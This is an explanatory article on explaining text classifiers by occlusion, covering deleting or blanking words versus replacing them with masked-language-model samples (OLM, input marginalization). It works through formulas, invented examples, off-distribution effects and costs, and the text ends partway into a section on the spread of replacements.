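# Explaining text classifiers by removing words or replacing them with language-model samples

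## How does removing a word explain a classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, takes a film review and outputs probabilities for "positive" and "negative" that add up to 1. Nearly all text classifiers are now neural networks, which compute their output from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting those parameters why a particular review was classified as positive. Occlusion is a way of finding out by removing a word from the review, running the classifier again on the remaining text, and recording how much the probability changes.

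Repeating this for every word gives each one a relevance, a number for its contribution to one chosen class (many authors call this "attribution" or "importance"). The explanation is local, meaning that it covers one prediction on one text. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on both a small network trained only for sentiment and a general-purpose chat model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) turns two such chat models, Llama and Mistral, into sentiment classifiers by instructing them to answer with the single word Positive or Negative. The probabilities the model assigns to those two words can then serve as class probabilities.

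Removing a word often leaves a sentence that no one would write. In 2020, research groups in Berlin and Seoul each proposed replacing the word with words that a language model predicts in its place. Both methods calculate the original word's importance the same way occlusion does, except that they replace the word instead of deleting it.

### The prediction difference

Write x for the text, f(x) for the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and r(i) for the relevance of word i. Then

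r(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The Berlin group, Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, took this formula from a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. An invented review with invented probabilities shows how it works. Suppose that a classifier assigns "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.90 for the class "positive", and that deleting the words one at a time gives these results:

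| Word removed | Probability of "positive" without it | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.35 | +0.55 |
| but | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| acting | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| plot | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| any one of the other four | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A positive relevance means that the word contributed to the class, and a negative one means that it detracted from it. Here "thin" has a negative relevance because the classifier rates the review as more positive without it. For the class "negative" every sign flips, since a loss for one class is an equal gain for the other. Harbecke and Alt generalize this as the class zero-sum axiom, which requires a word's relevances over all the classes to add up to zero.

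The relevances of all the words, however, need not add up to the prediction. In the table they sum to 0.64, while f(x) is 0.90. Some other explanation methods force the sum to equal the prediction. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, objects that this assigns relevance even where the classifier has detected no information for any class.

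Removing one word at a time can understate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains "superb" twice, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the probability may hardly change and both may appear nearly irrelevant. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, address this by averaging a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, which takes much more computation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places these methods and occlusion in a family of 26, and characterises each by how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a score. Occlusion makes the simplest choices for the behaviour and the score, using the class probability and a single subtraction, but choosing how to remove the word is harder.

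### What "without word i" can mean

A classifier takes only complete texts as input. Deleting or replacing the fourth word of a review produces another complete text, which we can choose to treat as the review without that word. Harbecke and Alt therefore describe the second term of the formula as "not accurately defined" until someone chooses an approximation.

Plain deletion drops the word and closes the gap. In the invented review, "The plot is thin but" becomes "The plot is but", and "but" moves from fifth place to fourth. Neural networks for text generally make use of position, so this is a second change on top of the missing word. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, delete single words to measure their influence on current language models, but avoid deletion when they want to suppress a word's influence, partly because it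 shifts every later token. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.)

Blanking replaces the word with a fixed placeholder, so the text keeps its length. The placeholder can be the unknown-word token, which normally stands for strings outside the vocabulary, or the padding token, which fills short texts out to a common length. It can also be the mask token, which marks hidden words during the initial training of networks such as BERT, the 2018 Google model that many classifiers in this literature are built on. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left the mask token out of their comparison, reasoning that it never appears while a classifier is learning its task.

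Another way to blank a word is to set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zeros. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) do this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. By contrast, the method Kim and colleagues call "zero erasure" replaces the token with entry number 0 of the vocabulary. In BERT, that entry is the padding token, whose embedding need not be zero.

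Hase and colleagues add an option that leaves the text unchanged. BERT and related models are transformers, networks that compute each token's internal representation partly from those of other tokens, using weights called attention. Hase and colleagues set the attention mask for the removed token to 0, so that no other token's representation uses it. Jiang and colleagues instead zero the stored vectors through which the word affects later tokens. The word's position then contributes nothing but still receives a share of the attention weight.

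*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses "removing a word" in yet another sense. The token's position stays, so the sequence keeps its length, but the token's value is unknown and could be any token in the vocabulary. Replacing a word with a language model's predictions relies on the same interpretation.

Even among simple methods, the choice between deleting a word and replacing it with an unknown-word token can greatly change the explanation. Harbecke and Alt explain a classifier's "negative" prediction for the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". When they delete tokens one at a time, the largest relevance is 1 after rounding, so removing a single token lowers the probability of "negative" from about 1 to about 0. When they replace each token with the unknown-word token instead, the largest relevance for the same classifier and review is 0.35.

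### Where the method comes from

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko presented occlusion in 2008 as a way to explain the individual predictions of any classifier. In image recognition, the usual reference is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). To test whether a network located the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. The part of a picture that produces the strongest internal response can differ from the part that most affects the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car,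 but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check their visualisations of internal features. According to Harbecke, this led to a second use of occlusion, which is to test other explanation methods. If an explanation ranks a feature as important, covering that feature should change the prediction.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They trained three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, on sentences from film reviews, and measured how erasing a word affected the probability of the correct label. For the most accurate network, the words with the largest effect included "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Because they scored the correct label rather than the predicted one, a negative score marks a word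 that misled the network. One positive review reads "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and the network did better without "skip". Several other words with negative scores also usually carry a sentiment, which the context had cancelled or reversed.

The method, often called leave-one-out, has stayed in use as models have grown, but it now takes more computation. A text of n tokens requires n further runs of the model, which is easy for a film review but impractical for a long prompt to a large model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each token. The number of runs it needs depends on the permitted error and not on n, provided that the model's response to partly suppressed tokens is smooth enough in a sense the paper defines.

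### Probabilities and log-odds

Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities. Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds instead, a measure that also goes back to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who called it the weight of evidence. The odds of a class with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the relevance of a word becomes

log₂ odds(x) − log₂ odds(x without word i)

Li and colleagues used a third scale, the relative change in the negative logarithm of the probability. (The formula as printed in their paper has the opposite sign from the scores they report, in which a positive number means that erasing the word did harm.) Take two invented cases in which the probability falls by the same amount:

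| Fall in probability | Difference of probabilities | Difference of log-odds | Relative change in negative log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.46 | 9.5 |
| from 0.55 to 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The odds drop from 99 to 9, a factor of eleven, in the upper row, but only from about 1.2 to about 0.85 in the lower row. Log-odds therefore magnify changes in probability near 0 or 1. They also have no upper limit, whereas a difference of probabilities always lies between −1 and 1.

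The scale does not change the ranking of words within a single text, because f(x) is the same for every word and, on each scale, a lower probability after removal means a higher relevance. The scale matters when averaging relevances over many texts, comparing their sizes between texts, or computing a correlation between two sets of them. An average of log-odds differences depends heavily on the texts about which the classifier was nearly certain, and a well-trained sentiment classifier is nearly certain about many texts.

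### Two kinds of language model

A masked language model can fill a gap with likely words because it predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The standard example is BERT, whose training hides 15% of the words in a passage and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. Given "The plot is ___ but the acting is superb", such a model can use "but" and "superb" to predict an uncomplimentary word. Harbecke and Alt used BERT to fill gaps, as did Kim and colleagues. BERT can also be trained further on labelled examples to make a classifier, so one experiment may use it both to fill gaps and to classify.

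An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying these predictions together:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To fill the same gap, an autoregressive model such as Llama or Mistral ordinarily uses only the words before it, "The plot is", so "clever" is as good a continuation as "thin". The words to the right can influence the choice only through extra computation, such as scoring the complete sentence with each candidate in place.

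### The datasets

Most of the central experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and draw on a handful of public datasets.

- SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has about 70,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
- SNLI has pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
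- MNLI sets the same inference task with about 400,000 pairs from several genres of text.
- CoLA has about 10,000 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical; "many evidence was provided" is one of the ungrammatical ones.
- MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item combines a question with a document. Hase and colleagues remove words from the document only, since the question determines what the classifier has to look for.

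CoLA differs from the other tasks because deleting a word from a grammatical sentence can make it ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. These two qualities are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the correct answers come with nicer-looking explanations, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.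 They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, and recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because a model's decision process is not observable. They rely on substitute measures, and different substitutes can lead to different conclusions.

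Occlusion scores measure the model's own behaviour, which seems to be an advantage, but a single score can combine several effects of a deletion. Jiang and colleagues deleted the word "and" from a partly written answer to a factual question. The model's probability for "complete" as the next word fell from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", which stayed at 12.1%, became the most likely next word. "And" is hardly a plausible explanation of the model's choice, but that doesn't make the explanation unfaithful, because the shift did occur. However, the deletion also moved every later token one place forward and left a sentence with a conjunction missing. The score can't separate the effect of losing the word from the effect of the oddity of the remaining text.

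## What goes wrong when the sentence with a missing word is unnatural?

Harbecke and Alt illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a sentiment classifier rates all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", which the classifier rates as negative, so "masterpiece" gets high relevance. But deleting "It" or "a" also leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so these words get high relevance too. In a negative review, almost no word appears to matter, because the classifier rates the sentence as negative before and after the deletion.

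Suppose the classifier gives "It 's a masterpiece." a probability of 0.95 for "positive", "It 's a failure." 0.95 for "negative", and anything ungrammatical 0.90 for "negative". If removing any word makes these reviews ungrammatical, every word in the first has a relevance of 0.85 for "positive", and every word in the second has a relevance of 0.05 for "negative". "Masterpiece" and "failure" would each have the same relevance as the "a" before them.

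The thought experiment shows only what could happen. Harbecke and Alt do not report a classifier that behaves this way, and their example of a negative review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", goes against the pattern because deleting one token reversed the prediction.

Kim and colleagues' classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. This gives the comma a relevance of about 2.5 on their log-odds scale, although it is hard to see how a comma could be evidence that a film is good. Losing the comma probably didn't cause the drop, since replacing it with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. More likely, the classifier responded to a padding token in the middle of a sentence, where padding never occurs in training.

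Both examples involve off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the classifier's training data. Researchers object to such inputs for different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not affect the others.

### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar text?

Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to assign lower probabilities to off-distribution inputs than to familiar ones. If so, removing any word lowers the probability somewhat, and unimportant words look important. They checked this with SST-2, which has sentiment labels for single words as well as for sentences. Over 500 explanations, neutral words had an average relevance of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with language-model replacement, which is consistent with the argument. However, a method that simply gave all words smaller scores would do equally well on this test, so the averages alone do not show that replacement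 is better at telling neutral words from important ones.

A model can also become more confident as words are removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took inputs from SNLI and from question answering about texts and images, and repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. On average, only about two words remained. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", yet the model still picked the right answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse on the shortened inputs, with accuracy falling from 76% to 28% on SNLI pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis.

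This procedure keeps only removals that leave the prediction unchanged, so it is bound to find cases where the model stays confident, and it cannot show how common they are. But it does show that the distortion can go in either direction. Another question in the same dataset is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage gives the practice grounds of both teams. Nobody could answer the question without "Broncos", but removing the word hardly changed the model's confidence, so occlusion would give it almost no relevance. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model and not the explanation, because the model really did neglect the word. But the score cannot rule out that the model may use "Broncos" when the word is there and make a lucky guess when it is missing.

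The classifier in the thought experiment is skewed towards one class on damaged inputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this skew missingness bias and documents it in image classifiers. Masking any small part of a photograph made some networks output the wrong class, and they seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the rest of the picture.

Damaged text can skew a classifier towards either class. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, removed words one after another from "The beautiful images and solemn words", which their sentiment classifier rated as 99.1% positive. The rating fell to 88.0% for "The and words", then rose to 94.6% when only "words" was left. If a classifier leans towards "positive" on damaged text, the result of the thought experiment is reversed, so words in positive reviews appear irrelevant and words in negative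 reviews appear important.

There are few tests on newer models. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection, using the example of "The movie was bad" cut to "movie bad", but the classifiers it explains are still BERT models. *Noiser* (2025) presents a method for explaining large language models and assumes that even a minor change to a token can push the input off-distribution.

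Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on medical exam questions. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured how much the overall frequencies of the model's answers changed from those on the intact questions. A linear correction to the model's output scores reduced this shift without changing the model itself, and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. Their measure compares only overall frequencies, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out and leave it at zero. Even their mildest setting replaces a tenth of the words, which in a long question is far more than occlusion removes.

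### Lost information or distribution shift?

Another objection, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), is that performance may fall either because the removed features carried information or because the altered inputs come from a different distribution than the training data (distribution shift). Without retraining the classifier, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from each cause.

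They demonstrated this with ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, so lost information alone cannot explain the drop to 0.5%. ROAR, an evaluation measure that retrains the classifier after removing features, is based on the same idea. Removing one word from a review is a much milder change than removing 90% of an image's pixels.

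Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity if we are talking about one trained model. Replacing certain features changed that model's prediction. A question about what the prediction would have been if such inputs had been familiar is about a different model, trained on different data. The retrained ResNet-50 is a different model because it learned to classify photographs from scattered pixels, which the original never had to do.

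We think the reply is correct about causes, since replacing the comma with padding did lower that classifier's probability by 0.089. But someone who reads the explanation will take 0.089 to be the comma's contribution to the prediction, which is a separate claim. Hase and colleagues base their own objection on this gap between what a score measures and what people take it to mean.

### Social misalignment

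Hase and colleagues, borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, call an explanation socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. They suggest that people expect a word's relevance score to reflect how the model has learned to interpret the word as evidence for or against a class. If the input without the word is off-distribution, the score also depends on things the model did not learn from the data. One is the random seed, which determines the starting values of the untrained parameters and the order of the training examples. Another is the model prior, roughly the tendencies a model has before it sees any data for the task.

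Their example is a BERT model that someone trains to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains by replacing the word with the mask token. Each text consists of one word, so nothing of it remains after the replacement, and every explanation subtracts the same number:

r(word) = f(word) − f(mask token)

The mask token is not in the dictionary, so the model cannot have learned f(mask token) from the training data. The value depends largely on the model prior and on the settings of the training run. Imagine two such classifiers that agree on every word in the dictionary but happen to give the mask token different probabilities of "positive". With invented numbers, the relevances for "positive" are:

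| Word | Probability of "positive" | Relevance if the mask token gets 0.30 | Relevance if the mask token gets 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.95 | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| decent | 0.70 | +0.40 | −0.20 |

"Decent" contributes to "positive" according to one explanation and detracts from it according to the other, although the two classifiers treat the word identically.

This is an extreme case, because a real review keeps all its other words after the removal, and the classifier has learned something about those words. Hase and colleagues claim only that explanations are misaligned to the extent that unintended factors influence them. They propose including texts with missing words in the training data, so that the model learns how to respond to them.

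Crothers and colleagues found that classifiers of similar quality can respond very differently to damaged text. They compared two classifiers of toxic comments, one built on BERT and the other on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. On intact comments, the two scored 90.3 and 90.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall. As they replaced more and more words with the unknown-word token, the BERT classifier kept its original prediction to the end for 9% of the comments, and the RoBERTa classifier for 86%. The task and data were the same for both classifiers, so they can't explain the difference.

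The evidence on random seeds is less worrying. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT with ten seeds each. For each of six explanation methods, they measured how much the position of the highest-ranked token varied between seeds, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. On artificial texts with random labels, where there was nothing to learn, the average was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. On a real task, detecting statements about causes, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the real task distinguished only three positions in a text, while the artificial one distinguished twenty.

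LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, was the most consistent method on the real task. It creates many off-distribution inputs, so its consistency suggests that the seed matters little once a classifier has learned its task well. However, this evidence comes from one task, and comparing seeds would not reveal a model prior that all ten runs share.

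### How much harm does one missing word do?

All these objections assume that a text with one word missing is strange enough to disturb the classifier. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT classifiers in *Double Trouble* by deleting a single token, or replacing it with a prediction from BERT, and remeasuring the accuracy. They used sentences from SST (the source of SST-2), e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations) and MultiRC.

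| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on intact texts | Fall after deleting one token | Fall after replacing one token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 points | 2.20 points |
| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 points | 4.86 points |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 points | 0.24 points |

Pham and colleagues conclude that the unnaturalness of these texts does not substantially hurt the classifiers, and they question whether explanations need realistic replacements. They found much larger falls when many words were missing. Some of the fall from one missing word isn't damage, since a classifier should change its prediction when a review loses the only word that carried its sentiment. There is also reason to expect robustness on SST, because the SST-2 training data include many fragments as well as whole sentences.

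Replacement does a little less harm than deletion, but this comparison makes it look better than it is, because BERT often puts the original word back, which leaves the prediction unchanged. In a separate count, BERT's first choice was the original token 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. If BERT restored words at the same rate in the accuracy test, the 4.86-point fall on e-SNLI came entirely from the other 41% of cases, where accuracy must have dropped by about 12 points. Here too, some of the changed predictions may be legitimate, since a new word can change the correct answer.

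Even so, the scores for individual words can be badly distorted when accuracy falls only slightly on average. Accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, which with two classes means the probability has to cross 0.5. Padding the comma lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which left the predicted class unchanged, but the comma still received a relevance of 0.089. Accuracy also doesn't show when a relevance is too low. For example, the model answered the question about the Broncos correctly with and without the team's name.

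The average also includes many harmless deletions. An SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so a fall of 3.52 points corresponds to roughly 0.7 tokens per sentence whose deletion turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, after subtracting those that do the reverse. These tokens are few, but each will be at or near the top of the ranking, where a reader looks first. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between a sentiment word such as "superb" and a comma in that position.

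## How do language-model samples replace a removed word?

Plain deletion and blanking both take away the word itself. Harbecke proposes taking away only the information that the word gives the classifier, which leaves the structure of the sentence alone. Suppose a smudge covers the last word of "The acting is ___". Someone who had to judge the review anyway could think of the words that might be under the smudge, decide how positive the review would be with each of them, and give more weight to the likelier ones. The same reasoning supplies the missing term of the occlusion formula:

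f(x without word i) = Σ p(w | context) · f(x with w in place i)

The context is all the text on both sides of the gap. The factor p(w | context) is the probability that word w fills the gap, given that context. The sum runs over every word that could fill the gap, including the original. The relevance of word i is still f(x) minus this sum.

Here is an invented case in which only three words fit the gap:

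| Word in the gap | Probability of the word, given the context | Probability of "positive" with it | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| wooden | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.60 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.65, and each word's relevance is its value minus that average. The relevances, weighted by the words' probabilities, always sum to zero (here, 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.18 = 0). This relevance compares the actual word with the words expected in that context, so a mildly positive word can have negative relevance where a very positive one is likely.

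Averaging also removes the arbitrary f(mask token) from Hase and colleagues' example of a classifier for single words. Language-model replacement would instead subtract an average of the classifier's outputs for real words. If all of those words are in the dictionary, two classifiers that give the same output for every dictionary word get the same explanations.

### Why this average?

The formula is older than its use on text. According to Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko suggested three ways to make a feature unknown in 2008: label it as unknown, which few classifiers allow; retrain the classifier without it; or average over its possible values. To keep the average manageable, they assumed that features are independent and weighted each value by its overall frequency. In a text, this would replace a removed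 word with "the" far more often than with "superb". Zintgraf and colleagues, who worked with images, instead predicted each patch of pixels from the pixels around it. Harbecke and Alt argue that the prediction should depend on the whole input.

Covert and colleagues also support the average with a proof that it is the only way to extend a classifier to incomplete inputs that is consistent with a given distribution of complete ones. In the invented case, half the reviews with this context contain "superb", a fifth "fine" and the rest "wooden", so any prediction other than 0.65 for the smudged review would contradict the classifier's predictions for the complete reviews. Blanking is also consistent, but only with a distribution in which the gap always contains the placeholder.

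If the classifier is also optimal, meaning that f(x) is the true probability of the class given the text, the average is the true probability given the text with the gap. The relevance then measures how much knowing the word changes the probability of the class. Covert and colleagues call this assumption optimistic. For a real classifier, the relevance is only a prediction minus an average of other predictions.

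They also warn that averaging over the data distribution can make a feature look important even if the model doesn't use it. This cannot happen when only one word is missing, because if the classifier doesn't use word i, its prediction stays at f(x) whichever word fills the gap. The average is then f(x) and the relevance is zero.

The sum requires p(w | context). For Harbecke, the ideal distribution covers all the texts on which users would expect the classifier to work. Nobody can specify that distribution exactly, so a masked language model provides an estimate. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies the same sum to a token in a prompt, using probabilities from the autoregressive model being explained.

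### The procedure

Both methods from 2020 follow the same steps for each word:

1. Run the classifier on the complete text and record f(x).
2. Put the mask token in the place of word i and give the text to BERT, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. Choose candidates, either by drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities or by keeping every token above a threshold.
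4. Put each candidate in the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
5. Average the outputs, giving each candidate a weight equal to its share of the draws or its probability.
6. Subtract the average from f(x), on the scale of probabilities or log-odds.

The mask token goes only to the language model, so the classifier always receives complete sentences. BERT does not receive the original word but may well predict it, in which case the word counts like any other candidate.

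Harbecke and Alt presented OLM at a student research workshop in July 2020. Kim and colleagues published input marginalization a few months later, believing that they were the first to raise the problem of off-distribution inputs for explanations of text classifiers. The two versions differ in several details:

| | OLM | Input marginalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit replaced | a word or punctuation mark | a BERT token |
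| Candidates | 100 random draws | every token with a probability above 0.00001 |
| Weight of a candidate | its share of the draws | its probability, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 |
| Score | difference of probabilities | difference of log-odds |

OLM's scores vary a little between runs because it draws replacements at random, whereas input marginalization gives the same result every time. The typical error of an average of 100 draws is a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual predictions. That standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5 for predictions between 0 and 1, so the typical error is at most 0.05. This is small next to a relevance of 0.5, but two words with relevances of 0.10 and 0.13 could easily switch order between runs.

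Kim and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities over the possible replacements, weighting each by its probability under the language model, and then convert the average to log-odds. One of their examples is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." In its place, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. The classifier's probability that the sentence is positive is 0.977 with "a" but only 0.457 with "not". If the remaining probability of 0.989 all belongs to the comma itself, for which the classifier's output is 0.979, the average is 0.978. The comma's relevance is then 0.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 2.5 when the padding token replaces it. "Not" changes the prediction a great deal, but it hardly affects the average because BERT considers it so unlikely.

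### What the sum costs

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and the full sum needs a run of the classifier for each of them. Nearly all are so unlikely in any given gap that leaving them out makes no visible difference. Kim and colleagues compared several shortcuts with the full sum:

| Candidates kept | Average number per gap | Correlation with scores from the full sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| probability above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
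| probability above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| probability above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
| probability above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |
| the 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| the 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 |

The chosen threshold, 10⁻⁵, needs about 2.6% of the full number of runs. A threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because some gaps have many more plausible replacements than others. Only a few tokens can follow "as well" in the middle of a sentence, while hundreds of adjectives can describe a film. A threshold of 10⁻³ keeps an average of 33 candidates and comes closer to the full sum than keeping the 100 most likely candidates does. These correlations measure how well each shortcut reproduces the full sum, not whether the full sum is a good explanation.

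For a sentence of 20 tokens, plain deletion takes 20 extra runs of the classifier. The full sum takes about 610,000 runs, which a threshold of 10⁻⁵ reduces to about 16,000 and a threshold of 10⁻³ to about 660. OLM takes at most 2,000 runs, and usually fewer, because BERT draws some words more than once and the classifier only has to process each distinct sentence once. Harbecke expects the number of distinct words to grow more slowly than the number of draws, since a few words are very common and most are rare.

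Leaving out candidates also makes the weights add up to less than 1. Kim and colleagues' formula corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights, but the algorithm printed in their paper omits the division. Following the algorithm as printed can produce large errors. Suppose the remaining candidates have a total probability of 0.95 and the classifier's output is 0.98 with each of them, as it is with the original word. The word makes no difference, so its relevance should be zero. Without the division, the weighted sum is 0.931 and the word gets a relevance of 1.9 on the log-odds scale.

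### "good film , but very glum ."

Harbecke's thesis contains a complete example of OLM, for an SST-2 review that reads "good film , but very glum ." The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, correctly rates it as positive, with a probability of 0.98. For each word and punctuation mark, Harbecke lists every replacement that BERT drew at least twice in 100 draws, along with the classifier's output. For "glum" the list is:

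| Replacement for "glum" | Number of draws | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bad | 26 | 0.003 |
| short | 11 | 1 |
| old | 5 | 1 |
| thin | 5 | 1 |
| dull | 5 | 0.058 |
| slow | 3 | 1 |
| boring | 3 | 0.0059 |
| small | 2 | 1 |
| dark | 2 | 1 |
| expensive | 2 | 1 |

These 64 draws average 0.47, so the relevance of "glum" towards "positive" is about 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51. The other 36 draws, each of a different word, could move this to anywhere between 0.32 (if they all gave 1) and 0.68 (if they all gave 0). Harbecke reports that no relevance in this review exceeds 0.57, so the relevance of "glum" is between 0.32 and 0.57, which is a clear contribution to the positive prediction.

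"Glum" gets a positive score because the prediction is much higher with it than with BERT's most frequent replacement, not because the word is praise. After "good film , but very", that replacement is "bad", which turns the prediction negative, while "glum" leaves it at 0.98. Without the 26 draws of "bad", the predictions for the other 38 listed draws average 0.80, and the relevance of "glum" would be only 0.18. Most of the score therefore comes from "bad", a word the reviewer didn't write.

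Kim and colleagues report a similar case with the opposite sign. In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, "bit" gets a negative relevance for the class "negative", because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism harsher. This score agrees with how people read the sentence. The score for "glum" is also arithmetically correct, but a reader who sees only the word highlighted as positive will probably misunderstand it. Showing the replacements, which OLM has already produced, next to the score would help.

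The same calculation for the rest of the review, again using only the listed draws, gives:

| Word | Listed draws | Examples of replacements, with the probability of "positive" | Average | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 75 | good (0.98), nice (0.46), bad (0.00008) | 0.74 | +0.24 |
| film | 55 | looking (0.96), news (0.018), idea (0.0011) | 0.41 | +0.57 |
| , | 88 | the comma itself (0.98), art (0.79) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
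| but | 94 | but (0.98), and (1) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| very | 68 | not (1), still (0.87), very (0.98) | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| glum | 64 | bad (0.003), short (1) | 0.47 | +0.51 |
| . | 100 | the full stop itself (0.98) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

BERT put the full stop back in all 100 draws, so its relevance is zero. The relevance would be zero even if the classifier relied on the full stop, and the same weakness affects every word that BERT can easily predict from the context. "Good" loses some of its relevance this way, because BERT drew it again 34 times. When Harbecke deletes words from this review instead, "good" gets almost all the relevance, because deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to about 0.

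Harbecke also sees a limitation in replacing one word at a time, because words can depend on each other. In a sentence of the form "good … but … glum", any two of the three words arguably determine the sentiment of the third, and those two remain when the third is replaced.

### The spread of the replacements

An average can hide very different sets of predictions. Harbecke and Alt therefore add a second measure, OLM-S (S for sensitivity), which is the standard deviation of the predictions over the replacements:

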